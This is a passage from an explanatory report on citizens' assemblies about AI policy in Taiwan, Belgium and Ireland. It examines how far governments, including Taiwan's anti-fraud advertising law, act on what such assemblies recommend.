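| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | A reply to each recommendation | A referendum that changed the constitution |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | To pass the proposals on "without filter" | Some adopted, many weakened, some rejected |

No government seems to have firmly promised in advance to act on an AI assembly's proposals. The Swiss assembly was a project of two universities, and the promises in Taiwan and Belgium were too vague to tell whether the governments had kept them. The evidence on firmer promises therefore comes from assemblies on other subjects.

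### How Taiwan's assembly worked

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon online discussing how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means keeping information accurate and reliable. The organisers called it an assembly but used the method of a deliberative poll. *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes how the event worked.

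The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers from 111, the government's number for official messages. Only 1,760 people gave usable replies, fewer than one in 100. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which ran the event with Stanford University, then chose participants to match the population by age, gender and region. They met in 44 groups of about ten, including 12 groups of digital industry workers. After watching short videos and discussing the options, each group sent two questions to a panel of experts. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 people completed the event and answered the survey before and after it.

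The group was much less typical in other ways. About 88% had a college degree. For work, 93% needed a computer or the internet, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. People who rarely go online may see the risks of online fraud differently, and hardly any of them took part.

Participants supported nearly everything in the survey. After the discussion, 85% agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the survey did not settle whether to rely on self-regulation or government supervision, the first question on the agenda.

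Support for most proposals fell during the afternoon. The share who wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms dropped from 83% to 56%, and the share who wanted the government to suspend AI systems that break the rules dropped from 90% to 84%. The ministry reported no control group, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

### What the participants proposed about scam adverts

In Taiwan, criminals had been using the faces of celebrities and business leaders in social media adverts for fake investments. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later described three ideas that came from different groups:

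- mark every advert as "probably scam" unless a verified person has signed it digitally
- make a platform pay the victim's full loss if an unsigned advert leads to fraud
- slow down the connection to a platform that ignores the rules

According to Tang, a language model combined ideas from all the groups into a package, and the participants voted on it. More than 85% were happy with it, the rest said they could live with it, and "it became law", Tang said.

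The ministry's own record doesn't include this vote, and none of the survey questions in it is about adverts. But adverts probably did come up. Four days after the assembly, Tang told Stanford students that participants favoured digital signatures and closer oversight of platforms, especially for paid content, according to a transcript on SayIt (2024). The ministry's summary also includes a call for reliable ways to verify information and prevent fraud. Even if 85% backed the package, some of them may have disliked one of its three ideas and accepted it for the sake of the others.

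### How much of the law was already planned?

Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July 2024 (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, describes what the act requires of Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok. The table compares these requirements with the three ideas and with what the government was already doing.

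| Idea, in Tang's account | What the act requires | Earlier rules and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on unsigned adverts | Platforms verify and disclose who places and pays for adverts, and adverts with AI-generated likenesses carry a label | Ministry planned compulsory digital signatures for advertisers |
| Platforms pay for losses | Platforms share liability if they know of a suspected scam advert and fail to act | Platforms had 24 hours to remove fake investment adverts or pay a fine |
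| Slower connections | Government can restrict traffic or access after serious breaches | Ministry planned to make large foreign platforms register locally |

The act is less strict than the first two ideas. Platforms can verify advertisers by other means, such as a one-time password or a bank account check, and unsigned adverts don't need a scam warning. A platform doesn't have to share liability for victims' losses if it removes a suspected scam advert within 24 hours of learning about it, suspends the account and helps the police.

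The government had probably started work before the assembly met. On 7 March, Tang told legislators that the economics ministry had agreed to hand over responsibility for large advertising platforms, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. On 27 March, Tang described the signature rule in detail to the Stanford students and said that the ministry had discussed it with Meta, Google and LINE. Officials are unlikely to have done all this work in the four days after the assembly. The 24-hour limit for investment adverts came from an earlier rule, which Chung and Chung describe in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*.

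The government was also under pressure to act on fraud. Reported cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023, and an opposition legislator blamed Tang's ministry. In May 2023 the legislature raised the maximum sentence for fraud with deepfakes to seven years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes* (2023). *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, lists two successive national plans against fraud and several packages of laws.

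Still, the assembly may have influenced the law. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) says that the Cabinet brought ministries together to draft a dedicated anti-fraud law in early April, after the assembly. The Cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). If the assembly did shape the bill, it was most likely in the provisions on shared liability and traffic restrictions, which both seem to go beyond what the ministry had described in March. Tang said that officials showed legislators the 85% figure and that the bill passed in record time. No party had a majority in the legislature, so evidence of broad public support could have helped.

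Taiwan would probably have passed a law against scam adverts without the assembly, though perhaps later or in a weaker form. Comparing the law with a draft from before 23 March would show what changed.

Tang's account also makes the process sound faster than it was. The law passed almost four months after the assembly, though in one version of the account it was regulating adverts after only two. Platforms did not have to verify advertisers until January 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the first fine came that May, when Meta had to pay NT$1 million (about US$33,000) over two adverts. Tang cites official figures showing that investment scams with deepfakes fell by more than 94% in 2025. Even if the law was responsible for the whole drop, the figures wouldn't show that the assembly led to the law.

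### What the ministry asked companies to do

In *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that participants' views would be "important references" for AI policy. It also promised to meet interested parties in late April, and held the meeting on 17 April. According to the ministry's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to do three things participants wanted: disclose when users are dealing with AI and cite sources, suspend accounts that keep posting deceptive content, and mark AI-generated images and video.

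The companies mostly described what they were already doing or had announced. Google, for example, had launched a tool for labelling AI-generated videos on YouTube the month before, but its representative couldn't say when the company would start penalising people who didn't use it. Tang told the companies that this was not a conversation with a regulator, although the ministry had taken charge of large advertising platforms the same week.

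Tang said the aim was to hold such assemblies at least twice a year. Unlike a single afternoon, a regular series would let participants ask what had happened to the previous group's proposals.

### Belgium's panel came too late for the AI Act

In the first half of 2024, Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and its foreign ministry used the occasion to convene a citizens' panel on AI. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the organisers drew the panel's 60 members from 16,000 invitations. The panel met over three weekends between February and April, according to AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations.

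The panel wrote nine key messages. According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), the first was that AI should help workers without replacing them, and that individuals, companies and unions all need to adapt. The facilitators explain in Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members described what is and isn't desirable rather than writing a list of recommendations. This made the messages easy to accept, because a minister can agree that AI should help workers without changing any policy. A minister would have to accept or reject a proposal that platforms pay for fraud.

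The members presented their messages on 25 May 2024, four days after national governments gave the AI Act their final approval. EU negotiators had agreed on its main points in December 2023, and the European Parliament had approved it in March. The Innovation in Politics Institute (2024) pointed out that the panel was not meant to debate a particular law, but the organisers' press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, noted a remaining gap between the act and citizens' concerns. If the panel had met a year earlier, Belgium could have raised those concerns in the negotiations.

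The response was friendly but vague. Belgium's foreign ministry said the panel's vision would "inspire" the European Commission and the Belgian government and inform their policies. In a speech reprinted by Kurzy.cz, the Commission praised the nine "clear messages" and took note of members' wish to contribute. Belgium held a federal election on 9 June, and Hungary took over the presidency on 1 July, so the politicians who commissioned the panel had little time to follow it up. Nobody seems to have traced a Belgian or EU decision to the nine messages, though they may have influenced some officials without leaving a record.

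### Why Ireland is a strong test

Ireland is probably the country best known for acting on what citizens' assemblies recommend. Its Constitutional Convention, made up of two-thirds randomly chosen citizens and one-third politicians, recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, then recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. The government had promised to answer each of the assembly's recommendations in parliament.

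Ireland is more likely than most countries to have a citizens' assembly on AI that changes national policy, because its officials know how to run assemblies and its voters have seen them lead to real changes. If an Irish assembly on AI achieved nothing, it would be a bad sign for countries without this experience, but they might also find an Irish success hard to repeat.

In December 2025 the Irish parliament's committee on AI made 85 recommendations, including a Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology and a national register of AI risks, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). On 9 June 2026 the committee repeated its call for an assembly. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, said that the government "must" set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government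 should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

NESC's *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), a report by the council that advises the prime minister on economic and social policy, had similarly argued that experts alone cannot decide the role of AI in society. It called for sustained public debate on which values to protect, which trade-offs to accept and where to draw red lines. The government "welcomed" the report the day it came out, according to the Department of the Taoiseach's *NESC Report* (2026).

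As of early December 2026, the government appears neither to have announced an assembly nor to have publicly ruled one out. Ministers' statements suggest that they prefer to consult organised groups. The day after the committee's second call, the prime minister, Micheál Martin, praised forums where the state meets employers, unions and civil society, in *Speech by Taoiseach Micheál Martin On the occasion of the 749th meeting* (2026). In October, Martin said that the government was creating a forum with unions and others to discuss AI and jobs, according to LBC's *Government does not 'envisage' public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). Unlike an assembly, such a forum can negotiate retraining or redundancy terms. But people who belong to no union or campaign group, including many of the teenagers whose worries Geoghegan cited, would have no seat on it.

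The committee had more success with its request for a national AI office by August 2026. The government established the office about a week before naming its board on 5 August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The office coordinates Ireland's enforcement of the EU's AI Act, so the government needed such a body anyway. No law requires a citizens' assembly or sets a deadline for one.

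Ministers may also have less to gain from an assembly on AI than from the earlier ones. Voters settled marriage and abortion in yes-or-no referendums on the constitution. An AI assembly could produce dozens of proposals on schools, jobs and data centres, some of which would cost money and some of which only the EU could carry out. Voters also rejected the most recent amendments to result from an Irish assembly, two on family and care, by large margins in March 2024, after the government had chosen different wording from the assembly's.

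### How often do governments adopt what assemblies recommend?

The OECD's review of public deliberations found follow-up information for only 55 cases. In about three-quarters of them, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they carried out none. These figures are probably too favourable, because organisers have more reason to publicise success than failure. Many of the cases were also local, and local projects such as redesigning a park are easier to carry out than national regulation of an industry.

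A high adoption rate can also overstate an assembly's influence. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations and the government adopts 12, a rate of 60%. If the government had already planned 10 of those 12, it adopted only 2 of the 10 new ideas, or 20%.

France's climate convention shows how hard it can be even to count the recommendations a government has adopted. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members made 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways. Many others changed before they became law. Members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, but parliament set the limit at two and a half. A minister and a campaigner could disagree about whether that proposal was adopted. When the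 members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

Macron's promise did not guarantee adoption, but it meant that journalists and members could compare each proposal with the law and ask ministers to explain the difference. Climate Assembly UK had a weaker link to the government because six parliamentary committees, rather than the government, had commissioned it. The government's independent climate advisers used its findings in their advice, but ministers had made no promise that people could hold them to.

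It probably helps when a government commissions an assembly, though governments also tend to commission assemblies on subjects where they already want to act. A duty to reply also seems useful, because it makes staying silent harder and gives members a response they can dispute. But a reply can still commit to little, as OpenAI's did when the company responded, as promised, to the Collective Intelligence Project's online vote.

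Members can put more pressure on a government by following up on recommendations. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent citizens' council has chosen subjects for assemblies since 2019 and checks what happens to their proposals. Politicians have to discuss the recommendations with the members and explain why they reject any of them. The region has fewer than 80,000 people, and it is unclear whether this would work as well in a large country.

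The content of a proposal may matter more than any of these arrangements. Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from public participation in Spanish towns and cities. Proposals were more likely to be adopted if they were cheap, fitted existing policy and had support inside the local authority. Proposals from well-designed processes also did better, but process design mattered less than these features. If the same is true of AI, governments will readily adopt labels for AI-generated adverts, which cost the state little, and will resist a tax on AI providers or a slower pace of development.

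### Is it only for show?

Critics of public consultation say it can make a decision look legitimate without giving people any influence over it. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made this argument in a 1969 article that ranked forms of participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control. She classed consultation as tokenism if nothing ensures that officials will take people's views into account.

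The Taiwanese results show why this worries people. Trust in the digital ministry rose by about nine percentage points during the event, to 68%, before the ministry had done anything with the recommendations. Tang also told the Stanford students that a day of deliberation helps inoculate people against manipulation. That is a respectable purpose, but it is public education, which a government can provide without listening to anybody's proposals. Belgium's panel is more open to Arnstein's charge, because its members gave up three weekends for messages that no institution had to answer.

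People who would leave the decision to politicians reply that voters cannot remove an assembly's members if their ideas fail, and that the members don't have to find the money for those ideas or weigh AI against hospitals and housing. A parliament that rejects an assembly's proposal may be doing its job. If Taiwan's government had been required to adopt every idea in the package, platforms might have had to label millions of legitimate adverts as probable scams.

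This is a strong argument against making recommendations binding, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. An elected government can keep the final decision and still tell members, before they start, which choices are open and when it will respond. It can also publish its existing plans then, so members don't spend time proposing what ministers have already decided to do.
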